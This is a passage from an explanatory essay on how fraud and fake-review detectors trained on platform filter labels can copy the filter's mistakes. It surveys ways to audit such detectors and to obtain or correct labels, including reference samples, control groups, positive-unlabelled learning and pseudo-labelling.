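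The twins also showed that the share of frauds found at a 1% false positive rate is a useless measure here. On the second version, a model given only the links still found 99.7% of the frauds at that rate, because innocent twins are a tiny fraction of all pairs. Chen and colleagues therefore declared the measure uninformative before their final test. They also recommend computing the AUC of each input on its own, which can reveal side effects such as the extra emergency contact.

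Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their twins rule out only the shortcut they were designed to block. That shortcut also came from a simulator, not a fraud filter. With real data, developers can't create a twin for each fraud, so they have to search for natural ones, such as a disputed and an undisputed payment from the same device.

Cases that reveal a shortcut may be hard to find. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) points out that methods which look for shortcuts among a model's mistakes need cases that go against the usual pattern, such as an honest review from a new account. But if the filter hid that review, it is labeled "fake", so a detector that copies the filter is counted as correct when it calls the review fake.

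### A small sample of reference labels

Reference labels, which come from evidence other than the filter, let a developer measure how well the detector finds fraud. The developer draws a random sample of cases the detector was not trained on and has each one labelled. Reading the reviews is not enough to label them reliably, since people were right only 52% to 65% of the time in the experiments that *Combat AI With AI* (2023) summarises.

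The developer can compute the detector's AUC on both the filter's labels and the reference labels. A much lower AUC on the reference labels suggests that the detector is copying the filter, although carelessly assigned reference labels would also lower it.

The developer can also check whether the score varies with the suspect cue among cases with the same true label. For account age, the developer would take only the genuine reviews and calculate how often a review from a new account scores higher than one from an established account. If the detector ignores account age and everything related to it, this happens about 50% of the time. The table shows the results of both checks for the detectors from the earlier example.

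| Detector | AUC against the filter | AUC against fraud | Chance that a genuine review from a new account outranks one from an established account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses account age only | 0.79 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Recognises every fraudulent review | 0.63 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Has both kinds of information and learns the filter's flag rates exactly | 0.87 | 0.84 | 100% |

One comparison isn't enough. In the last row, the two AUCs differ by only three points, but the detector ranks every genuine review from a new account as more suspicious than every genuine review from an established one. A result above 50% doesn't necessarily mean the detector uses a shortcut, because honest newcomers may write more like fraudsters. A developer can check for this by comparing new and established accounts whose reviews are otherwise similar.

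The remaining calculation counts how many of the filter's errors the detector repeats. Suppose the detector in the last row flags the 1,284 reviews it ranks highest, the same number that the filter flags. It would flag 50% of the genuine reviews that the filter wrongly flagged, but only 8% of the other genuine reviews. It would miss 97% of the frauds that the filter missed, and 57% of those the filter caught.

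Some repeated errors occur on hard cases that any detector would get wrong. To find out how many, researchers can train a second detector on the same inputs but with labels from another source. If it avoids most of the repeated errors, the first detector probably learned them from the filter.

How many reference labels are enough depends on the precision required. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

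1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin is widest when p is one half. With 400 cases, it is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / 400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. It is about 10 points with 100 cases and about 2.5 with 1,600.

If half of the 400 cases are fraudulent, AUC has a similar margin of error, which by a standard approximation is 4 points at an AUC of 0.84 and 6 points at 0.50. In a random sample from the example, only about 40 of the 400 reviews would be fraudulent, and the margin would be 8 or 9 points. That is precise enough to expose the detector that uses only account age, whose two AUCs are 29 points apart, but not to confirm a gap of three points. The count of repeated errors would be based on about 35 wrongly flagged reviews and 23 missed frauds, but a difference as large as 50% against 8% would still be clear.

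Searches for a study that had run this test on a detector trained with Yelp's labels found none. The published work comes close in several ways:

- Kennedy and colleagues trained detectors on Yelp's labels and on the hotel fakes that Mechanical Turk workers wrote to order, but they tested each detector only on the kind of data it had learned from.
- Nilizadeh, Aghakhani and colleagues (2019), in *Think Outside the Dataset*, looked for restaurants whose ratings had shifted on Yelp but not on TripAdvisor. They used these shifts and the judgements of crowd workers to label 5,655 Yelp reviews. A detector trained and tested on those labels was 97% accurate. The labels could serve as a check on Yelp-trained detectors, but the researchers used them only for their own.
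- *Combat AI With AI* declines to treat filtered reviews as fakes. It trains detectors on fakes written by the language model GPT-3 and then looks for suspicious reviews among those that Yelp had not filtered.

How well Yelp-trained detectors find fake reviews is therefore still unmeasured, after more than a decade of published scores.

Checking individual cases can reveal a detector's errors, as research on bots shows. Many studies of Twitter bots relied on Botometer, a tool that scores how bot-like an account is. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) argues that these studies had examined false positives and artefacts of the method rather than bots. It recommends ignoring claims about bots unless the researchers list the accounts so that others can check them. Estimating how common such errors are requires a random sample, because examples of misclassified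 people only prove that errors exist.

### Why feature-importance plots can't settle the matter

Many papers defend a detector with a plot that ranks its inputs by their influence on its scores. SHAP, a popular method, divides each score into contributions from the individual inputs. Such a plot can show that a detector uses account age, but not whether account age predicts fraud or only what the filter picks out.

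This is because the plot depends on the detector, which depends on the filter's labels. In the earlier example, the filter could flag the same share of new accounts' reviews whether 10% or 50% of those reviews were fraudulent. A detector trained on account age and those labels would be the same in both cases, and so would its plot.

Plots can also hide a cue such as account age. If a detector uses a stand-in for age, such as a missing profile photo, the plot may show the photo as having all or part of the influence. Hays and colleagues add that their trees showed that a few questions are enough for a high score on the dataset, which SHAP and a similar method, LIME, could not have shown.

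*ShortcutProbe* (2025) describes the same difficulty in image recognition. Without labels that record both the true class and the misleading cue, such as "waterbird on water", it is hard to tell a sound model from one that is "right for the wrong reasons". Importance plots are still an easy way to choose which cues to test.

### A protocol for one review dataset and one payment dataset

YelpChi is a suitable review dataset because Yelp has since revised many of its labels. The full version has 67,395 reviews by 38,063 authors, and Yelp filtered 13.23% of them, according to *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022). For payments, the IEEE-CIS data is suitable because a developer can reconstruct a client identifier.

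Before training, the developer writes down the suspect cues and the results that would count as evidence of a shortcut. For YelpChi, the cues could be review length, the author's number of reviews and links to the author's other reviews. For IEEE-CIS, they could be the client identifier and every input that summarises a client's payments.

| Step | YelpChi reviews | IEEE-CIS payments | Result that suggests a shortcut |
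|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | Train a tree with up to four levels of questions | The same | The tree comes within five points of the detector, and its questions match a suspect cue |
| Another dataset | Test on reviews that another company's investigators labelled | Skip, unless another dataset has the same inputs | The score falls close to chance, although the reviews are of similar businesses |
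| Suspect inputs | Retrain without the cues, then on the cues alone | The same | The cues alone earn most of the score |
| Splits | Keep each author's reviews together; then test on reviews that Yelp later relabelled | Train on the first three-quarters of the period; score known and new clients separately | The score is much lower for new authors or clients, or follows Yelp's abandoned labels |
| Matched pairs | Pair a filtered and a recommended review of similar length, for the same business, by authors with similar numbers of reviews | Pair a fraud-labelled and a genuine-labelled payment by the same client | AUC within the pairs is close to 0.5 |
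| Reference labels | Label 400 test reviews without using the filter | Ask the data's owner to investigate 400 test payments | The score follows a cue among genuine cases, or the detector repeats most of the filter's errors |

The matched pairs in this protocol are a weaker test than the payroll twins because they rely on the existing labels. They measure how much of the score remains when the suspect cues are equal, but the remainder could come from another pattern the filter introduced. If the payment data yields few pairs because almost no client has both fraudulent and genuine payments, the people who prepared the data may have applied one fraud label to all of a client's payments.

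Because fraud is rare, the reference sample has to be drawn carefully. If the test set is a fifth of YelpChi, it has about 1,780 filtered reviews and 11,700 recommended ones. A developer could label 200 from each group to include enough filtered reviews. Each filtered review in the sample then represents about 9 in the test set and each recommended one about 58, and every calculation has to use these weights. A single fake among the 200 recommended reviews changes the results noticeably, so the margin of error will be wider than 5 points. The developer can estimate it by resampling the labeled reviews many times, with replacement within each group, and measuring how much the results vary.

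For the payments, 400 cases picked at random would include about 14 frauds, and an AUC of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Sampling by label helps here too. But outside researchers can't check the labels, because the data doesn't identify the cardholders they would need to phone. Only the company that supplied the payment data, or the banks that issued the cards, could find out which labels are wrong.

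## Labels obtained without the filter, and ways to train with filter labels

Some fraud leaves evidence that doesn't depend on the platform's filter. For example, some sellers recruit fake reviewers in Facebook groups that researchers can join.

### Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook

*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) used these groups to identify Amazon products with bought reviews. It found about 23 active groups a day in 2020. The groups had an average of 16,000 members each, and an average of 568 review requests were posted per group per day. A seller posts a picture of a product. A member buys it on Amazon, leaves a five-star review and gets the money back through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. The review has to be realistic enough to get past Amazon's filters.

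Research assistants randomly sampled the advertised products every week from October 2019 to June 2020, collecting about 1,500 in total. For comparison, the researchers added 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same Amazon search results. The fraud label therefore marks products whose sellers asked for fake reviews, whether or not Amazon's software flagged the reviews.

The researchers then linked any two products that shared a reviewer. Ordinary products get their reviews from millions of scattered customers, but members of the Facebook groups review one advertised product after another, so those products end up linked to each other. Two measures of this pattern turned out to be the most useful inputs:

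- The *clustering coefficient* is the share of pairs among a product's neighbours that are themselves linked. A product with four neighbours has six such pairs, so if five of them are linked, the coefficient is 0.83.
- *Eigenvector centrality* is high for a product whose neighbours are themselves well connected.

The detectors were random forests, trained on 80% of the products and tested on the rest.

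| Inputs | AUC | Review buyers caught | Competitors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four network measures | 0.890 | 80% | 84% |
| Clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality only | 0.879 | 79% | 83% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 0.874 | 75% | 86% |
| Words in the reviews | 0.857 | 56% | 93% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34% | 79% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83% | 88% |

In the earlier worked example, a detector trained on filter labels beat the filter by averaging out errors that looked random. He and colleagues' argument that reviews flagged by a platform can't, by definition, teach anyone to find the fakes that evade its filter is therefore too strong as a general rule. It does hold for fakes that a filter misses consistently, and the Facebook groups probably produce many of those. Platforms tend to be more cautious with new users than with experienced ones, while these results suggest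 that some experienced reviewers post many fakes. A detector that had learned to classify reviews from people with long review histories as genuine would misclassify those fakes.

The Facebook labels are also biased. A seller who asks friends for reviews, or writes them alone, doesn't draw on a shared pool of reviewers and may not show up in the network. The researchers also found all their review buyers in the same few groups, which makes those products more likely to share reviewers. Some of the network measures' success may therefore come from how the researchers collected the data.

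The labels for the comparison products are less certain than those for the advertised ones, since a competitor may have bought reviews somewhere else. If a detector correctly flagged that competitor's product, the result would be counted as a false alarm. The labels also apply to whole products, which have honest reviews as well as fake ones. Review buyers are common in this dataset. If sellers had bought reviews for only one product in ten, the detector with all the inputs would have a precision of 44%.

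To see whether the pattern was general, He and colleagues sorted 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups without using any labels. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those identified as having purchased reviews. But the identifications came from the detector trained on the Facebook sample, which used many of the same inputs as the sorting, so the agreement is weak evidence that those products' reviews were purchased.

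### A Yelp sting and a second review site

The economics paper *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used reviews filtered by Yelp as a stand-in for fake ones to study which restaurants have most reason to cheat. It reports that Yelp had filtered roughly 16% of restaurant reviews, and that chain restaurants, which depend less on their Yelp rating, were less likely to have positive fake reviews. Luca and Zervas also checked their results against businesses caught in a sting while trying to buy reviews.

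This kind of check concerns businesses, not individual reviews. Suppose Yelp hides 15% of an honest restaurant's reviews and 30% of a cheating restaurant's. The share of hidden reviews would then help identify which restaurants cheat. But every hidden review at the honest restaurant would be genuine, and so might about half of those at the cheating one. Filter labels can therefore be accurate enough to compare groups of restaurants but too inaccurate to train a detector on single reviews. Even the comparison is valid only if the filter makes similar mistakes in each group. If chains attract a different kind of honest reviewer, their lower rate of hidden reviews may not mean less fraud.

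Nilizadeh and colleagues built OneReview, a system that compares restaurants' Yelp ratings with their TripAdvisor ratings. It is based on the idea that a change such as a new chef should affect a restaurant's ratings on both sites, while someone buying fake reviews has to pay for each site separately. For 6,068 restaurants, the researchers averaged the ratings by month and used change-point analysis to find sudden shifts. They treated a shift on Yelp as suspicious if TripAdvisor's ratings moved the other way or showed no matching shift around the same time.

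A mismatch between the sites doesn't show that any reviews are fake, let alone which ones, because honest diners might have complained on only one site. The researchers had crowd workers judge 1,700 randomly chosen reviews, and 92 got enough votes to count as fraudulent. About 29 of the 92 were among the suspicious reviews, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

The training labels also depend on Yelp more than one would expect from the method. Of the 841 reviews labelled fraudulent, 379 were suspicious reviews that Yelp had moved to "Not Recommended", 370 were duplicates posted under different names for the same business, and 92 came from the crowd workers. Auditing a Yelp-trained detector with this dataset would require leaving out the 379, which are 45% of the fraud labels.

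### Fakes written by a language model

A researcher who generates a fake review knows for certain that it is fake. *Combat AI With AI* used GPT-3 to write a fake based on each of 12,000 New York restaurant reviews by members of Yelp's "Elite" programme, who are active reviewers that Yelp has vetted. The researchers then trained another language model, GPT-Neo, to tell the fakes from the originals. It was right 95.5% of the time on held-out reviews. People who compared a real and a generated review side by side were right 57% of the time.

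The researchers next ran the detector on 131,266 reviews by ordinary users that had passed Yelp's filter. It flagged 8.48% of them, and the researchers conclude that up to that share were machine-written. That figure is doubtful because the detector's precision and recall on the balanced test set imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.2% of the real reviews there. At that rate, it would have flagged roughly half as many of the 131,266 reviews even if people had written all of them. With a much stricter cutoff, it flagged only 0.10%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true share, because these reviews have no true labels.

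The error rate may be higher for ordinary users, because all the genuine training examples came from Elite members. The flagged reviews took 2.3 seconds less to read on average, so by the paper's formula they were about 160 characters shorter. If GPT-3's versions tended to be shorter than the originals, the detector may have learned that short reviews are fake, much like a detector trained on Yelp's filter.

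The labels also record whether a person or a language model wrote the text, not whether the review is dishonest. A detector trained on them is unlikely to catch a paid reviewer who writes by hand, and it may miss fakes from a language model with a different style. Generated fakes are therefore good training data for finding text from similar generators, but they have the same basic weakness as fakes written to order by Mechanical Turk workers.

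### Approving a random share of blocked payments

A company can estimate what would have happened to the payments it blocked by approving a small random share of payments, whatever their score, and waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute. Tax and colleagues describe these approved payments, called a control group, as a common but expensive remedy in e-commerce.

An example shows how the weighting works and what it costs. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000 and wrongly blocked payments at 0.1% of legitimate ones. Suppose a company with these rates processes a million payments, and its model flags 800 of the 1,000 frauds. The company approves a random 5% of the flagged payments.

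| | Payments | Fraudulent | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 998,201 | 200 | 998,001 |
| Flagged | 1,799 | 800 | 999 |
| Flagged but approved at random | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Estimate for all flagged payments (the row above × 20) | 1,800 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each flagged payment had a one in 20 chance of approval, so each approved one represents 20 flagged payments. The company sees only the 200 frauds it failed to flag and the 90 flagged payments it approved at random. From these it can estimate that the model catches 80% of fraud and that 44% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. If the company had recorded every flagged payment as fraud, half of its fraud labels would have been wrong.

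At $100 per payment, the 40 frauds cost $4,000, while the 50 genuine customers complete their purchases. The estimate of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because it comes from only 90 payments. Approving 20% of the flagged payments would halve the margin but raise the cost of fraud to $16,000.

The same weights can be used in training. Weighting often fails because some kinds of payment are never approved. A control group avoids this problem by giving every kind of payment some chance of approval, and the company knows that chance exactly because the company set it.

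In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how Stripe adapted the method from research on online advertising. If a developer deploys a fraud model and trains a successor the same way a year later, the successor may do much worse in validation. Manapat attributes such a drop mainly to the first model's blocking, not to fraudsters changing their methods. The figures in the talk are invented, so they don't show how many payments Stripe lets through or what this costs the company.

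Manapat considers it wasteful to approve the same share of payments at every score, because the company learns little from approving payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. It's better to approve more payments just above the cutoff and very few at the top. The weights then depend on the chance of approval, so a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts 10,000 times. At Stripe, such large weights made the first running estimates of precision and recall, calculated over 90 days, jump whenever a single heavily weighted payment entered or left the period.

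Another difficulty is that a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so a company that makes a new random choice each time will probably let one attempt through. Manapat recommends making one random choice for the whole checkout session. The company can reuse the data to compare any number of new models or cutoffs.

Tax and colleagues suggest choosing which payments to approve by looking for those where the expected loss is small or the model is unsure. An approved payment is especially informative because it reveals both the outcome of approving it and what blocking it would have achieved, while a blocked payment reveals neither.

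Control groups fix the problem of missing outcomes, but they don't reveal frauds that cardholders overlook. The method also has no real equivalent for reviews, because publishing a hidden review doesn't produce a chargeback or any other sign of whether it was fake.

### Estimating errors without approving any payments

In *Virtual Control Group*, Tocker (2022), who worked at Meta, writes that regulation or the way a product works often makes control groups impossible. Tocker proposes estimating how many blocked payments were fraudulent from similar payments that went through. The method is to train a simple model on approved payments to predict fraud, then find, for each blocked payment, the ten approved payments with the closest predicted risk. The share of frauds among these matches is the estimated share among the blocked payments.

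Tocker tested this on the European card data, in which every payment has a label. A made-up policy blocked the 100 most suspicious payments in half of the data, and the method estimated what share of them were fraudulent without using their labels. Over 1,000 trials, it was off by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Matching payments by their chance of being blocked, a more common technique, was off by 9.8 points.

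The test was fairly easy, though. Half of the dataset has about 246 frauds, so even if all 100 blocked payments were fraudulent, well over half of the frauds were available as matches, far more than a good filter leaves. The method also assumes that a blocked payment is no riskier than an approved one with the same inputs, which is false if the filter uses information that the matching model lacks.

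Its margins of error can also be too small. In one simulation, the true relationship between the inputs and fraud was more complicated than the model allowed, and the method's 95% intervals contained the right answer only 76% of the time. The method is useful for noticing that a filter has become worse, but a company that can afford even a small control group should prefer one.

### Treating unflagged cases as unlabelled

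Developers who can't get independent labels can still change how they use the filter's labels. One option is to stop treating unflagged cases as genuine. *Positive-unlabelled learning* does this by training on known frauds and a larger, unlabelled set that may contain both frauds and genuine cases.

The simplest version makes two assumptions. Everything the filter flags is fraudulent, and the filter catches the same share c of every kind of fraud. In the earlier formula, the false positive rate q(x) is then 0 and the hit rate r(x) is c, which leaves

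f(x) = c × p(x), so p(x) = f(x) / c

where f(x) is the chance of a flag and p(x) the chance of fraud. If the filter catches 40% of fraud, a review with a 30% chance of being flagged has a 75% chance of being fraudulent. To estimate c, a developer can average the model's scores over flagged cases that it didn't train on. This works if the inputs identify those cases as fraudulent with near certainty.

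Because these rates are constant, the filter labels already give the right ranking. The correction improves only the estimate of each case's risk, and therefore the choice of cutoff.

Both assumptions are wrong for the filter in the example with 10,000 reviews, which flags many genuine reviews and is harsher on new accounts. A detector that uses account age would give flagged reviews an average score of 0.33. The correction would then put the risk for new accounts at 0.45 / 0.33, or 136%, when the true figure is 10%. A probability above 100% is obviously wrong, but with other numbers the result could be just as wrong and look plausible.

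Yelp's labels fit the assumptions badly too, since its stated reasons for hiding a review go well beyond fraud. Chargebacks fit better, because most disputed payments really are fraudulent, while the undisputed ones include frauds nobody has noticed yet. Tax and colleagues accordingly list positive-unlabelled learning among the ways to handle labels that arrive late.

More flexible versions let the share of fraud caught vary with the inputs. They then have to use a single observed rate to estimate both how risky a case is and how likely the filter is to catch it. That requires further assumptions, and the choice of assumptions can determine the answer.

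### Filling in missing labels

If people investigate only some cases, a developer can use a model to estimate the labels of the rest. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studied this in medicine, where hospital records may count patients as healthy because nobody tested them. A bank does something similar when it records payments as genuine because nobody investigated or disputed them.

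Their method starts with a model trained only on tested patients and a second model that predicts who gets tested. It then repeats two steps:

1. Keep the test results of tested patients, and give each untested patient the first model's current estimate, such as 0.3, in place of "healthy".
2. Retrain the first model on these labels, lowering its estimates for untested patients who resemble those whom doctors usually test.

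The adjustment in the second step is meant to offset uneven testing. If doctors test one group less often, its recorded rate of illness is too low compared with other groups' rates. Lowering the estimates where testing is common narrows that difference.

Chang and Wiens tried the method on simulated patients, a quarter of whom doctors had tested. Its median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy and 0.815 for a model trained only on the tested patients. But the new method was more reliable than training only on tested patients. Across different versions of the simulation, its AUC never fell below 0.768, while the tested-only model's fell as low as 0.623.

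On records of 5,301 real patients, with simulated decisions about whom to test, the new method had an AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on all the true labels. A flexible version of positive-unlabelled learning did worse than the new method on both datasets. Chang and Wiens suggest that this is because it ignores negative test results, which are trustworthy.

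The method assumes that test results are correct and that the inputs include everything that affects both illness and the decision to test. It also can't learn about kinds of patient whom doctors never test. Neither dataset involves fraud, but the simulation suggests that an easy first step for a fraud team would be to leave uninvestigated cases out of training instead of labelling them genuine. That is safe only if investigators look at a wide range of cases. At the Norwegian bank DNB, where investigators looked only at alerts, models needed some uninvestigated transactions in training to recognise ordinary ones.

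eBay has tried something similar with blocked payments. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a detector on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million that an older system had blocked. The detector learns by reinforcement: it decides to block or pass a payment and receives a reward, a number that says how good the decision was. For approved payments, the reward depends on whether the cardholder later disputed the charge. Blocked payments have no such outcome, so the researchers had a language model write a rule for rewarding decisions about them.

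The language model could use 14 inputs, including scores from older fraud models, but its final rule uses only two, the score from eBay's newest model and the type of buyer. Broadly, the rule rewards blocking when the score is above a threshold and passing when it is below. The detector is therefore learning from another model's scores for the blocked payments. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if those scores are informative about such payments, and that the old system's bias could otherwise carry over.

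The rule also favours repeating the old decisions. It adds a bonus of 0.5 for blocking at the first of two checkpoints, to stop fraud early. For example, if a previously blocked payment from an established buyer has a score of 0.60, below the threshold of 0.70, passing it at that checkpoint earns 0.18, while blocking earns 0.50.

The researchers tested the detector on payments from April to July 2026. The table shows how many percentage points of money-weighted precision it gained or lost compared with a detector trained only on approved payments, with the cutoff set to catch a given share of the fraudulent money.

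| Fraudulent money caught | April | May | June | July | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +2.8 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +4.8 | +4.7 |
| 85% | +2.8 | −5.3 | −1.2 | +5.0 | +2.4 |
| 90% | −2.1 | −1.4 | −7.2 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

The gain is consistent only in the first row. In the last row, the detector did worse in three of the four months but better over the whole period, for which the researchers chose the cutoffs separately. The test labels were chargebacks, which blocked payments can't have. So the results are some evidence that blocked payments help a detector classify payments that go through, but they don't show whether it classifies the blocked ones correctly, which a small control group would reveal.

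### Removing inputs tied to the filter

The simplest method is to remove any input that the filter uses or affects. In 2013, Mukherjee and colleagues left out votes, friends and other features that filtering can change. The method assumes that the remaining inputs don't reveal the removed ones and are unrelated to the filter's mistakes. Both assumptions were true in the example with 10,000 reviews, where removing account age helped. Measured gains on real data are harder to find.

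Nilizadeh and colleagues labelled 4,814 reviews genuine, of which 4,200 were by Elite users and had received several "useful" votes. They therefore removed three inputs that they had used to make the labels: Elite status, the review's useful votes and its similarity to other reviews. But they kept the reviewer's number of friends, number of reviews and total useful votes, which could stand in for Elite status because all are likely to be high for Elite users. They didn't report how removing the three inputs changed the results.

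The detector was highly accurate on the labelled reviews, but it flagged 47% of all 805,000 Yelp reviews as fraudulent. It had probably learned to recognise Elite users and treated many other people as fraudsters. The researchers considered the 47% figure unreasonable and used the detector only on reviews from suspicious periods, where it flagged 85% in the smaller of two sets. This restriction made the total more believable but didn't correct what the detector had learned.

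Removing every input about the author would be safer, but the detector would perform worse. The Amazon study gives an idea of how much worse, because its labels don't come from a filter. The detector built by He and colleagues in that study had an AUC of 0.857 with only the words of the reviews and 0.932 with all inputs. A developer who accepts a loss of that size to avoid copying a filter needs some reference labels to find out whether it was worthwhile.
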